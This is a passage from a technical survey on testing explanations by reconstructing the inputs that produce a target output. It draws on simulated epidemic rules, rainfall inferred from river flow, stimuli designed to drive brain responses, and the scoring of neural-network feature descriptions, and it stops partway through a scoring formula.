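A constant input can be harder to beat than a random one. Take the 20-litre oscillation from the previous section, without the rain and with the tap free to vary. Holding the inflow at 10 gives a root-mean-square error of 14.1 litres. An inflow that makes the volume swing by the right amount but at a random time gives an error of about 18 litres, averaged over all possible timings, because its peaks often fall in the target's troughs. A reconstruction with an error of 17 litres would beat the typical random oscillation but do worse than holding the inflow constant.

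### Placing an error on a scale

The same error can be good for one target and poor for another, depending on what was possible. Two reference errors make it easier to interpret. Let $E_0$ be the error without an explanation, $E_{\min}$ the error of the best permitted input, and $E$ the error of the reconstruction. Then

$$\text{score}=\frac{E_0-E}{E_0-E_{\min}}$$

is 1 for the best possible reconstruction, 0 for one that does no better than having no explanation, and negative for one that does worse. For the 40-litre oscillation, with a constant inflow of 10 as the case without an explanation, the results are:

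| Inflow | Root-mean-square error (litres) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best permitted inflow | 2.1 | 1 |
| True equation, negative values set to zero | 5.2 | 0.88 |
| Constant inflow of 10 | 28.3 | 0 |
| Ten-day delay explanation | 32.0 | −0.14 |

The score shows that the true equation removes most of the avoidable error, even though its error of 5.2 litres could look like a failure on its own. The score is useful only if $E_0$ and $E_{\min}$ are far apart. If the gap between them is smaller than the tolerance, as with the rain and the nearly fixed tap, the tester can't use the target to distinguish a good explanation from none and should choose another target.

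The score also depends on the baseline used to represent having no explanation. A constant inflow of 10 is a harder baseline to beat than an inflow chosen without information about the target, because it already uses the target's average volume. When the generator is a language model, the fairest $E_0$ is the same model's error without the rules. Biswas and colleagues report neither this error nor the best achievable error for the unseen ruleXplain targets, so readers cannot place their "reasonable accuracy" on the scale.

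### Some allowed inputs or all of them

A rule such as "testing is low, then rises slowly" allows a great many inputs, and full-set reproduction requires all of them to work, not just the one the generator tries. Martí-Pérez and colleagues describe a related trade-off in their rules about time series. Phrases such as "slow recovery" resemble the way people describe curves, but their vagueness makes them hard to apply consistently, especially near the boundary between two classes.

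To test the whole set, the tester first has to give the words numerical limits. "Low" might mean a testing rate below 3 per cent, and "slow rise" an increase of 1 to 3 percentage points over two weeks. The tester can then draw random inputs within these limits and run them all. If the explanation failed for 5 per cent of the allowed inputs, the chance that 59 random draws would all succeed is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 per cent. A run of 59 successes is therefore good evidence that fewer than one allowed input in twenty fails. This conclusion depends on how the tester draws the inputs, and it doesn't rule out rare failures, since 59 draws will almost certainly miss a failure that affects only one allowed input in 10,000.

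A search for counterexamples is better at finding rare failures. Engineers call this *falsification* and use it to look for conditions under which a controller breaks a rule written in temporal logic. They replace the yes-or-no result with a number that measures the margin by which the rule holds, so that an optimiser can search for conditions that lower it. In calculating this number, "throughout these days" becomes a minimum over the days, and "at some time in these days" becomes a maximum.

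Take ruleXplain's resurgence rule, in which a slow rise in testing of people with symptoms, together with high testing of people without symptoms, leads to a resurgence. Suppose that "high" means at least $h$, and that a resurgence means an increase of at least $r$ infections over the count a week earlier. The condition on testing of people without symptoms then holds if

$$\min_{56\le t\le 70}\big(X_a(t)-h\big)\ge 0$$

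and the resurgence occurs if

$$m=\max_{71\le t\le 85}\big(Y(t)-Y(t-7)-r\big)\ge 0$$

The optimiser searches for testing rates that satisfy the first inequality, and the corresponding one for people with symptoms, while making $m$ as small as possible. If it finds a case where $m$ is negative, the rule is false as written. It might try very heavy testing for the first eight weeks. If the epidemic was over by day 56, no later pattern of testing could restart it, and the rule would need a further condition about how many carriers remain.

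Someone could reasonably defend the resurgence rule as part of a package for reconstructing one kind of curve, because the other five rules would not have allowed such heavy early testing. But they would have to concede that the rule doesn't hold by itself, although its formula has no condition on earlier testing. The tester can run separate searches over inputs that satisfy a single rule and inputs that satisfy all the rules needed for the target.

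### Sufficient and necessary causes

Even if every input the explanation allows works, the explanation may leave out other inputs that work equally well. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for crashes of a simulated car. A *sufficient explanation* is a smallest set of obstacles that causes the same crash when all the others are removed. A *necessary explanation* is a smallest set whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash.

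In one of the paper's examples, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 makes no difference because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are still there. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents the crash, although these two alone would not cause it. An engineer needs a sufficient explanation to reproduce the crash and a necessary one to prevent it, and neither can be derived directly from the other.

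For a reconstruction test, the two claims are

$$S\subseteq R\quad\text{(sufficient)}\qquad\qquad R\subseteq S\quad\text{(necessary)}$$

An explanation is sufficient if every input it implies reproduces the target, and necessary if every input that reproduces the target is among those it implies. Sampling from $S$ tests sufficiency. Testing necessity requires looking for successful inputs outside $S$, for example with the same direct search that measures the best achievable error. Adding conditions is an easy way to make an explanation sufficient. If heavy testing of people without symptoms is enough to end an epidemic, then so is heavy testing of people without symptoms combined with moderate testing of people with symptoms. The added condition makes $S$ smaller and so less likely to include inputs that fail, but it also suggests that testing people with symptoms matters when it may not.

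Whether a set of inputs is sufficient can also depend on background conditions. Under the crash study's formal definition, a set of obstacles is sufficient if it causes the crash on an otherwise empty track. With other obstacles present, the car might steer differently and miss the ones that caused the crash. Similarly, a testing pattern that ends a simulated epidemic at one infection rate may not end it at another. A claim of sufficiency should therefore specify which conditions may vary, and the tester should vary them.

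### What the generator contributes

When an explanation allows many possible inputs, the generator has to choose among them, and a capable one may choose well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. A language model or an epidemiologist may recognise an epidemic curve even if the prompt calls it $Y$, and recall that infections usually fall after people with the disease start to isolate. Success then reflects both the rules and the generator's own knowledge.

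A tester can separate what the rules contribute from what the generator already knows by using a generator with no knowledge. A simple program draws inputs at random from those that the rules allow, and the tester compares its success rate with that of random draws from the whole permitted range. If 30 per cent of the inputs that the rules allow reproduce the target, compared with 2 per cent of all permitted inputs, the rules contain real information but are far from sufficient. If both rates are 2 per cent and a language model succeeds every time, the model must be supplying the missing information.

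The other control is to run the capable generator with and without the rules, keeping everything else in the prompt the same, including any hint about how the inputs affect the output. Such hints can also mislead the model. ruleXplain's printed prompt for writing inputs describes the relationship as "direct", which would mean that higher inputs go with higher outputs. If the epidemic experiments used this wording, the hint was wrong, since more testing should reduce infections.

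Both versions should also encourage the same amount of reasoning. In Martí-Pérez and colleagues' test, rules raised a language model's accuracy from 38 to 92 per cent, even though they added no information to the example curves. People in an earlier study had reached 96 per cent from examples alone. The improvement therefore came from putting the pattern into words. A generator that receives finished rules may benefit in the same way, so a fair comparison would let the generator without rules write down its own analysis first.

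Biswas and colleagues instead compared the real rules with falsified ones on their unseen targets. This is weaker evidence, because the falsified rules may have done harm without the real ones helping. For the tank's 20-litre oscillation, the advice "keep the inflow at 10" contains no information about how to make the volume oscillate, and its error is 14.1 litres. That is still half the 28.3-litre error of a falsified explanation that reverses the correct swing.

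Falsified rules are still useful for checking that the generator uses what it receives. The tester learns more by changing one rule at a time. If reversing the resurgence rule leaves the error unchanged, a successful reconstruction doesn't support that rule.

Another improvement is to compare the real rules with many random shuffles instead of a single deliberately wrong set, which can't show how well arbitrary pairings usually do. ruleXplain's six epidemic rules pair six input patterns with six output phases, and two of the patterns are identical, so there are 360 distinct ways to pair them. A tester could try the real rules and 99 random shuffles of the pairing, with several attempts for each because a language model's answers vary. If the pairing were arbitrary, the real rules would be no more likely than any shuffle to have one of the five lowest average errors, so that result would be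 fairly good evidence that the pairing matters.

A generator's performance without rules depends on how well it can work out a system's behaviour from raw curves. In *SymbolBench*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could find equations, networks of on-off switches, and causal links between series. They report both strengths and limitations, and combine the models with genetic programming, a search method that repeatedly alters and selects candidate formulas. They also stress the value of knowledge about the subject, which is a reason to run the generator without rules both with the subject hidden and with it revealed. If rules help only when the model isn't told that the curves show an epidemic, for example, they may add little to what it could have recalled.

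Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025), in *TempoBench*, found a large difference between predicting outputs and explaining them. They gave language models the complete rules of small systems that change state in response to on-off signals. One system handles changes to a computer program. A new change goes forward to review only if the tests pass and a reviewer approves. Once it is in review, the next step is the same whatever the signals are. The models had to trace what a system would do, then identify which earlier inputs were necessary for a given output.

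The six model configurations traced between 75 and 96 per cent of steps correctly. Where at least one input was necessary, they identified the right set only 21 to 33 per cent of the time. Including too many inputs accounted for more than 94 per cent of the errors by models without extended reasoning, and 75 to 84 per cent of the errors by models with it. Small models improved after training on such problems, so the weakness may not last. The models in the study are also no longer among the strongest.

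These models were given the systems' rules, so the result doesn't measure how well they infer behaviour from raw curves. It is more relevant to the rules a model writes, because a model that lists too many necessary inputs will tend to write rules with unnecessary conditions. Such rules can still be sufficient, so every input they allow may reproduce the target. Reconstruction would then miss the mistake these models made most often, and the tester would have to find it by removing one condition at a time and checking whether the output still appears.

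## When the true inputs were measured: rainfall inferred from river flow

Hydrologists can infer rainfall from a river's flow and compare it with rain gauge records. This is a test of recovery, because the gauges record the input that actually occurred. Hydrologists can't feed the inferred rainfall to a real river and see what happens, because they can't control the rain. In the best trials, inferred and measured rain agreed closely from day to day but less well from hour to hour, partly because a river smooths out short bursts of rain, so different rainfalls can produce almost the same flow.

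### From flow back to rain

A *catchment* is the land that drains to a given point on a river. In *Are hydrologic systems complex, or just complicated*, Kirchner (2008) proposed that some small catchments behave as if they held all their water in a single tank, with the flow depending only on how full the tank is. Kirchner called using this idea in reverse, to infer rainfall from flow, doing "hydrology backwards", and developed it in a longer paper in 2009. *Assessing the simple dynamical systems approach in a Mediterranean context* (Adamovic, Braud and colleagues, 2015) sets out the derivation.

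It starts from the water balance. If $V$ is the water stored in the catchment, $P$ the rain, $E$ the evaporation (including water that plants release) and $Q$ the flow of the river, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=P-E-Q$$

Hydrologists express all of these as depths. One millimetre of flow is enough water to cover the whole catchment one millimetre deep.

If flow depends only on storage, each flow corresponds to one amount of stored water. The *sensitivity* $g(Q)=dQ/dV$ is the increase in flow for each extra millimetre in storage. Multiplying the water balance by it gives

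$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=g(Q)\,(P-E-Q)$$

Nobody can measure the storage of a whole catchment directly. On dry nights, however, rain and evaporation are both close to zero, and the equation reduces to

$$g(Q)\approx-\frac{dQ/dt}{Q}$$

The speed at which the river falls in dry weather therefore gives the sensitivity at each level of flow. Once $g$ is known, the hydrologist can solve the equation for rain:

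$$P=\frac{dQ/dt}{g(Q)}+Q+E$$

Evaporation is usually small while it is raining, so the method leaves out $E$ and replaces any negative result with zero.

The leaky tank from earlier sections is the simplest case. It loses a tenth of its contents each day, so its sensitivity is always 0.1. In a real catchment, the sensitivity changes with the flow. For the upper Ardèche at Meyras, in southern France, Adamovic and colleagues found

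$$\ln g(Q)=-3.74+0.65\ln Q-0.20\,(\ln Q)^2$$

with $Q$ in millimetres per hour. At a flow of 1 millimetre an hour, $g$ is about 0.024, so a rise of 0.1 in one hour implies about 5.2 millimetres of rain. At a flow of 0.1, $g$ is only about 0.0018, and a rise of just 0.01 implies about 5.5 millimetres. In dry conditions, a small error in measuring the flow therefore becomes a large error in the inferred rain.

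This is a demanding test of the single-tank explanation because the sensitivity is estimated only from hours when the river is falling, while the rain is inferred mostly from hours when it is rising. If storm water often ran over the surface and reached the river without entering storage, the river would rise faster than its dry-weather behaviour suggests, and the inferred rain would be too heavy. The gauges provide an independent check that could reveal this error, whereas feeding the inferred rain back into the same equation would return nearly the same flow whether or not the equation was right.

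### Trials in Wales and elsewhere

Kirchner's 2009 paper tested the method on the headwaters of the Severn and the Wye at Plynlimon in mid-Wales, two catchments of about 9 and 11 square kilometres. *From runoff to rainfall* (Herrnegger, Nachtnebel and Schulz, 2015) reports that the correlations between inferred and measured rain were 0.81 and 0.88 for hourly values and 0.96 and 0.97 for daily ones. It also states that deriving the sensitivity requires rain records only to identify dry periods. Because the amounts of rain in the storms were not used, the close match is good evidence that these two catchments behave much like single tanks.

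Later trials had more mixed results. The table gives daily correlations, which for the Ardèche are the square roots of the $R^2$ values that Adamovic and colleagues report.

| Place | Catchments | Basis of the inversion | Daily correlation with measured rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plynlimon, Wales | 2 | Dry-weather flow | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Luxembourg | 24 | Dry-weather flow | 0.81 to 0.98, mean 0.91 |
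| Ardèche, France, November to March | 4 | Dry-weather flow | 0.64 to 0.85 |
| Austrian foothills, June to September | 2 | Model calibrated on measured rain | 0.87 to 0.92 |

Krier, Matgen and colleagues carried out the Luxembourg trial and described it in *Inferring catchment precipitation by doing hydrology backward* (2012). Herrnegger and colleagues report that the trial covered a single year and that the size of the catchment made no systematic difference. The inferred rain was more accurate when the soil was wetter. One likely reason is that dry soil can absorb a shower before any of it reaches the river, and rain that doesn't affect the flow can't be inferred from it.

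*Catchments as simple dynamical systems, at different scales* (Kirchner, Liechti and colleagues, 2009) applied the approach to small catchments in Switzerland and California. One of them, Rietholzbach in Switzerland, contains a lysimeter, a block of soil of about 3 square metres that sits on a scale. Weighing it measures the stored water directly, so researchers can compare the true relationship between storage and flow with the one they infer from the lysimeter's outflow. This checks the middle step of the explanation, which comparing inferred and measured rain tests only indirectly. Kirchner and colleagues call the inference of rain from these rivers semi-quantitative. Adamovic and colleagues report that a later study by Teuling's group at Rietholzbach had good results in wet periods and poor ones in dry periods.

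### Summer in the Ardèche

Adamovic and colleagues used hourly records from 2000 to 2008 for four steep catchments of 17 to 103 square kilometres in the Ardèche, where summers are dry and autumn storms are violent. To find the sensitivity, they chose night-time hours from November to March with less than 0.1 millimetres of rain in the previous six hours and the next two. They then inferred rainfall for the whole year.

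From November to March, the daily $R^2$ ranged from 0.41 at Meyras to 0.72 on the Altier. In summer, the method greatly overestimated the rain in the other three catchments. The paper links poor performance in dry periods to high evaporation and inaccurate measurements of low flows.

The single-tank equation also cannot explain why these rivers rise and fall every day in summer. Their flow changes as evaporation weakens and strengthens, often by more than 20 per cent either side of the daily average. In the equation, flow without rain can only fall, because $-E-Q$ is always negative, so any rise must come from rain. With the Meyras formula, a daily rise from 0.08 to 0.12 millimetres an hour would imply more than 20 millimetres of rain on a cloudless day. The later fall doesn't cancel this out, because the method replaces negative rain with zero. This probably contributed to the summer overestimates,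 and the fault could easily go unnoticed in the winter records used to build the explanation.

The rain measurements also had problems. On the Borne, one of the four rivers, the records showed 1,633 millimetres of rain a year and 1,579 millimetres of flow, which left an implausible 54 millimetres for evaporation. Adamovic and colleagues assumed that the flow was right and the rain wrong, so they raised the rain figures by 27 per cent on the Borne and 20 per cent on the Altier, and lowered them by 19 per cent on the Thines. Multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change a correlation, so the $R^2$ values are unaffected. But agreement in the amount of rain is no longer an independent result in these three catchments.

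For Meyras, where the paper leaves the rain data unaltered, it reports a mean bias of 7.9 millimetres a day even in the winter months, while rainfall there averages only about 4.4 millimetres a day over the year. Unless the bias was calculated only over rainy days, the inferred amounts were poor, and the abstract's claim that they agree well "in timing and amount" is overstated.

Forward and inverse tests also ranked the catchments differently. Adamovic and colleagues ran the equation forward on measured rain and scored the simulated flow by its *Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a simulation no better than always predicting the average flow. Over the nine years, the Thines had the lowest score, 0.55, but the second-best inferred rain. Meyras scored 0.68 but had the worst inferred rain. The comparison is rough because the forward scores cover all seasons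 and the rain results cover only the winter months. Still, a tester relying on the forward scores would have expected better inferred rain at Meyras than on the Thines.

### Two Austrian catchments

Herrnegger and colleagues inverted a more complicated model, with separate stores for water on leaves, in the soil, in shallow and deep ground, and in the river channel. Its equations are hard to solve for rain, so for each hour, a program searches for the rainfall between 0 and 50 millimetres that brings the simulated flow closest to the observed one. It then updates the stores and moves to the next hour. Unlike Kirchner's equation, this model needs measured rain for calibration, which sets 10 of its 12 parameters.

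To check the program, the researchers simulated flow from known rain with 20,000 random sets of parameters. The inversion recovered the rain exactly every time. As with Murray-Smith and Lu's simulated ship, the test shows that the algorithm works but not that the model describes a real catchment.

They then inferred rainfall from real flow in two catchments, the Schliefau and the Krems, for the summers of 2006 to 2009. The inferred rain correlated strongly with a nearby gauge for daily totals, but the hourly correlations were only 0.48 to 0.55. Measured rain also correlated weakly with that gauge from hour to hour. Austria's weather service produces a rainfall map from radar and a different set of gauges, 10 to 35 kilometres away, and its hourly correlation with the nearby gauge was 0.46 in one catchment and 0.47 in the other, slightly lower than for the inferred rain. For daily totals, the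 map did slightly better than the inferred rain, at 0.93 in both catchments. Much of the hourly disagreement may therefore come from the difficulty of measuring rain over a whole catchment.

The inferred rain might have matched the nearby gauge only because the researchers had calibrated the model on that gauge. To test this, they calibrated the model on the rainfall map instead. If calibration explained the match, the inferred rain should have moved closer to the map and further from the gauge. In the Schliefau catchment, its hourly correlation with the map stayed at 0.28, and its correlation with the gauge barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.52. With the model calibrated on the summers of 2006 to 2008, the inferred rain also matched the gauge better in 2009, which no calibration used, than in those three summers. So the flow itself must have supplied most of the information about when it rained.

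### Different rain, almost the same flow

Even with a perfect flow record and an exact single-tank equation, the flow would determine only $P-E$ at every moment, not the rain itself. Five millimetres of rain with two millimetres of evaporation has the same effect on the flow as three millimetres of rain with none. This matters most in summer. In the Schliefau catchment, about 60 per cent of the summer rain evaporated, so the inferred rainfall total depends heavily on how well the model estimates evaporation.

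The water already in the ground adds to the uncertainty. Herrnegger and colleagues inferred rain for the Krems from the same flow record with three different starting amounts of stored water. The normal amount gave 30 millimetres of rain in the first month, half the normal amount gave 111, and one and a half times the normal amount gave 9. The three estimates took nine months to converge.

A catchment also smooths its input. Suppose the sensitivity is constant at 0.024 per hour and 10 millimetres of rain fall within a four-hour period, either all in one hour in the middle or evenly at 2.5 millimetres an hour. During those four hours, the two resulting flows differ by at most about 0.09 millimetres an hour, and afterwards by less than 0.1 per cent. If the river was already flowing at 1 millimetre an hour, the largest difference is less than a tenth of the flow. Herrnegger and colleagues put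 the usual uncertainty of flow measurements at 5 to 20 per cent, so it might not be possible to tell a cloudburst from steady rain using a river gauge.

Kretzschmar (2016), in *Reversing hydrology*, found this effect in records taken more often than once an hour. The inferred rainfall was smoother than the observed rainfall, yet it generated almost the same flow, with an $R^2$ of 95 per cent. In the Austrian inversion, the rain inferred for the largest flood on the Krems was instead more jagged and intense than the measured rain, because the program inferred a burst of rain from every small rise in the flow and no rain from every small fall. This jagged rain also reproduced the rising flow very well when it was run through the model. An inferred rainfall can therefore be too smooth or too rough and still pass a test that compares only the flows.

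Rainfall totals over longer periods are easier to recover. In another simulation, Herrnegger and colleagues added random errors of about 10 per cent to the flow before inferring rainfall from it. The correlation between inferred and true rainfall fell to 0.82 for hourly values but remained at 0.998 for daily ones.

### When the true input matters

For some purposes, any input that produces the output will do. An engineer who wants to know whether a dam can withstand a certain flood only needs a storm that would cause that flood. The storm need not have happened, and its rain can be smoother than real rain. A health authority that wants to flatten the next wave of infections only needs testing rates that would do so.

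A claim about what happened needs more support than a reconstruction that matches the output. Suppose a street floods, and its residents and the city disagree about whether the rain was too intense for the drains, which might cope with 2.5 millimetres an hour but not with 10. The two showers in the example produce nearly the same river flow, so an inferred rainfall that reproduces the flow can't settle the dispute. An inquiry into last year's epidemic has the same problem if it concludes that heavy testing ended a wave just because a reconstruction with heavy testing matches the curve. Lighter testing of a different group might match it equally well.

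The flow can still support claims about what the adequate inputs share. Both showers deliver 10 millimetres in four hours, so the total is a much safer inference than the peak. To find these shared features, a tester can collect many different inputs that reproduce the output, much as ruleXplain did for its fitted curve, and report only what nearly all of them have in common.

River flow contains more information about daily rainfall totals in wet weather than about the hourly pattern of rain, so failure to recover those totals is much stronger evidence against the single-tank equation than failure to recover the hourly pattern.

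### Networks trained to infer rain

A neural network can learn to infer rain from examples without any explanation of how a catchment works. In *Can discharge be used to inversely correct precipitation?* (2025), Manoj J, Loritz and colleagues trained two sets of networks on 1,800 European catchments. Both sets received daily temperature, radiation, basic facts about each catchment, and a rain estimate from a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines forecasts with observations. One set also received the river's flow, including the flow for the next seven days, since a river responds after the rain. The researchers used data from 1980 to 2005 to train the networks to predict a gauge-based rainfall map, then tested them on later years.

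The median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was about 13 per cent higher with flow than without it, and about 29 per cent higher on days with more than 5 millimetres of rain. The two sets of networks had the same design and training period, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding flow. River flow therefore contains information about rain that the weather data lack, especially about heavy rain.

The researchers also looked at floods in four smaller catchments outside the training data. In the Ernz catchment in Luxembourg, the flood carried more than four times as much water as the rain inferred by the networks without flow. In the Sueiro catchment in Spain, the nearest gauge was over 60 kilometres away. If the gauge-based map were right, 79 per cent of the rain would have had to run off. With the rain inferred by the networks with flow, the figure was a more plausible 40 per cent. Manoj J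 and colleagues chose these floods partly because the reanalysis had represented the storms badly, so the cases show what flow can add in favourable conditions rather than how much it usually adds.

They then put the inferred rain into a conventional model of the Elsenz-Schwarzbach catchment in Germany. The simulated flow had an efficiency of 0.70, against 0.57 with rain from the reanalysis. This check is partly circular, because the networks had inferred the rain from the same river flow that the model was then used to reproduce.

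Across Europe, the inferred rain was too light on wet days and too similar from one day to the next. The paper attributes the low peaks partly to training on mean squared error. When several rainfalls could explain the same flow, a network keeps this error low by predicting something between them, as some of Thorpe and colleagues' methods did for the starting conditions of waves. The prediction can then be smoother than any rainfall that might have occurred.

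Good results from such a network don't support any particular explanation of how rain becomes flow. Kirchner's inversion follows from the claim that flow depends only on storage, so poor results can count against that claim. The network, however, learned from measured rain which patterns in the data go with which amounts, and it would use any helpful pattern, whether or not rain had caused it. If the researchers had added air pressure, for example, the networks might well have improved, because pressure often falls before rain, but that wouldn't mean that rain had caused the fall.

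A learned inverse is still useful as a benchmark for explanations. If a network inferred rain from flow alone much more accurately than the single-tank equation in the same catchment, the flow would contain information that the equation doesn't use, and hydrologists would have reason to look for a missing process. If both did badly, the cause might be unreliable measurements or rain that left little trace in the river. The networks in this study can't serve as that benchmark directly, because they also received a rain estimate from the reanalysis, which Kirchner's method doesn't use.

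## Inputs built to drive brains and neural networks to chosen responses

Unlike hydrologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers can give a system the input they have worked out and measure its response. They choose a response, work out which picture or sentence should produce it, and show that to an animal, a person or a neural network. In most of these experiments, the target is a single response, such as how fast a neuron fires just after a picture appears, rather than a trajectory.

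A single response has no phases or delays, so producing one gives no evidence about timing, and it is much easier than producing a hundred daily counts in the right order. Researchers usually want the strongest possible response, so they set no exact target or tolerance, and an input succeeds if it produces a stronger response than the comparison inputs. Even a response stronger than any on record differs from earlier ones only in strength. However, the inputs go into the real system, so the test doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy.

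### Pictures and sentences chosen by a predictive model

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo tried to make neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, fire beyond the range that natural-looking pictures produce. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, describes the design. Three monkeys saw 640 grey pictures of objects such as faces, boats and chairs on random natural backgrounds. The researchers built a model of each recording site from the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then synthesised pixel patterns that the model predicted would produce very high firing, and showed these to the monkeys.

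The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* reports that the measured responses in experiments of this kind match the predictions. This is good evidence for the predictive model, because the synthetic patterns look little like the pictures used to fit it. But the model is a large set of connection strengths, so its success doesn't provide an explanation a person can read. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* quotes one of the researchers: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

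*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* started with the image that should excite each neuron most, then created varied images that should keep its response high. As controls, the researchers changed the original image in random directions, always by less than in the varied images. In living mice, the controls produced only 55 per cent of the response that the varied images did. The method had therefore found changes that affected the neuron's response less than smaller random changes did.

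Researchers can also search for images that strongly activate a neuron without using a model to predict its responses. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, macaques saw a batch of images, and an optimiser used a neuron's firing rate to choose the next batch. Such a search could help show how close images designed with a predictive model come to producing the neuron's strongest achievable response.

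Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the same approach to sentences. The language network is a set of brain regions, mostly on the left side, that respond to spoken, written and signed language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the network's average response to a sentence from the internal activity of the language model GPT2-XL. For sentences not used in the fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.38. Noise limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.56.

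The researchers then ran the model on about 1.8 million sentences and picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. The high group includes "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the low group includes "We were sitting on the couch". This is a harder test than predicting responses to random sentences, because choosing the most extreme predictions tends to select sentences for which the model's errors are large.

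In three new people, the first group of sentences produced a response 85.7 per cent higher than ordinary sentences did, and the second group produced one 97.5 per cent lower. When the researchers tested four more people, presenting sentences of the same type in blocks, the responses were 12.9 per cent higher and 56.6 per cent lower. The direction was the same in both designs, but the size of the effect varied so much that the larger figures shouldn't be taken as typical.

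Tuckute and colleagues also constructed sentences by altering random ones step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. In two people, the constructed sentences raised the response by 57 per cent but failed to lower it. They suspect the failure occurred because many of the constructed sentences resembled lists of words, which the model had not seen during fitting.

These experiments tested the predictive model. The study also offers a plain-language description, that the language network responds more to surprising, ungrammatical and implausible sentences. Among the 1,000 ordinary sentences, the response correlated at about −0.3 with how probable, grammatical and plausible a sentence was. But the model picked the 500 test sentences, and it may have relied on other features too. Testing the description itself would require writing new sentences from it alone. If a writer took it literally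 and produced strings of random words, brain scans could show whether they still caused a strong response.

### Short explanations turned into stories

*Generative causal testing* adds this step. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) reduced predictive models to short phrases, such as "food preparation", and tested the phrases in the scanner. They studied *voxels*, small cubes of brain about 2.6 millimetres wide, in three people who had each listened to 20 hours of stories.

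For each voxel, the researchers fitted a model that predicts its response from the words in a story. They found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses, and GPT-4 summarised them in five candidate explanations. They then generated new phrases to fit each candidate and kept the explanation whose phrases had the highest predicted responses. GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on the explanation for one voxel, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

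If an explanation is right, its voxel should respond more to the paragraph written for that explanation than to the others. This happened in 41 of 51 voxels, compared with the roughly half expected if the explanations were useless. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations of the voxel's activity. The other paragraphs are a good control because the same generator wrote them in the same style for different explanations. However, the researchers had picked voxels whose responses they could predict well and for which models built on two different language models agreed, so the success rate for ordinary voxels would probably be lower.

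To judge the size of the effect, the researchers estimated the largest increase their approach could achieve. For the person with the most data, this ceiling was between 0.53 and 0.83, depending on how they limited extreme predictions. The average increase was 0.26, or about a third to a half of the estimated ceiling. The ceiling is rough because it comes from the predictive model, and a voxel with the explanation "birthdays" exceeded its own estimated ceiling.

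The prompts also asked GPT-4 to include some of the phrases with the highest predicted responses, so the explanations did not fully determine the stories. Other voxels with the same explanations, for which GPT-4 had received no phrases, showed an average increase of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the intended voxels. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the meaning that the explanation captures, though some may come from the phrases.

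Antonello and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failures. A paragraph might not match its explanation, it might not raise the model's predicted response, or the model might be wrong about the brain. The paragraphs matched their explanations well and raised the predicted responses, so the researchers concluded that most failures came from the predictive models. Supporting this, voxels on which the two models agreed more closely also responded more strongly to their paragraphs. ruleXplain's refinement loop lacks such checks, so a mismatch there could come from either the rules or the numbers.

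An explanation can pass the test and still be too narrow. The "birthdays" voxel responded more to the paragraph written for it, but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain specialises in birthdays and suggest the voxel may respond to social gatherings in general. A story about a birthday party fits both explanations, so it can't distinguish between them, but a story about a funeral reception or an office meeting might.

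A voxel may also respond to several unrelated subjects. When the researchers tested two explanations for the same voxel, usually only one worked. They blame their method of finding explanations, which relies heavily on the phrases with the highest predicted responses.

The researchers ran a stricter test on three brain regions that respond to places. The explanations first found for each region also drove the other two, so the researchers looked for explanations that would drive one region but not the others. "Location names" worked for the retrosplenial cortex, and "unappetizing foods" worked for the parahippocampal place area. The explanation for the occipital place area, "spatial positioning and directions", still drove all three. The food result shows that the explanation found depends heavily on the question asked. It identifies a difference between the parahippocampal place area and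 its neighbours, but few people would accept it as an account of what a place area does.

The researchers used the same kind of search to test whether parts of the language network differ. They found no text that drove one part while suppressing the average response of the others, and took this as strong support for the view that the parts work alike. The search could have missed such text, however.

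### A whole pattern as the target

One attempt by Antonello and colleagues looks more like a full reconstruction test, because its target was a pattern of activity across many voxels. They chose a checkerboard in the prefrontal cortex, with some patches active and others suppressed. They gave this pattern to an existing program for decoding language from brain scans, as if it were a real recording, and the program produced the text most likely to have caused it. After ChatGPT made the text more coherent, a participant read it in the scanner.

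The text did not consistently produce the checkerboard, for at least two possible reasons. It was odd and hard to follow, unlike the stories used to fit the predictive model, and the researchers suspect that the brain may not be able to produce such a pattern at all. The text came directly from the decoder, so the failure isn't evidence about verbal explanations.

In another attempt, a person heard a story chosen to make the relevant voxels vary widely. The researchers added up the responses from different moments, giving more weight to those that should resemble the checkerboard. The total correlated with the target at 0.67. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the whole pattern never had to appear in the brain at once.

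### Scoring descriptions of network features

Researchers use similar tests on artificial neural networks, where they can measure every internal response exactly. A *feature* here is either a single artificial neuron or a pattern of activity that another program extracts from many neurons. Its *activation* is a number for how strongly it responds to an input. Automated methods write a short description of each feature, such as "coffee mug", and researchers need to know whether the description is right.

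Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test descriptions of neurons in image-recognition networks. A text-to-image program turns the description into a set of pictures. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. If $A_1$ contains the neuron's activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ those on the controls, the main score is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{|A_0|\,|A_1|}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

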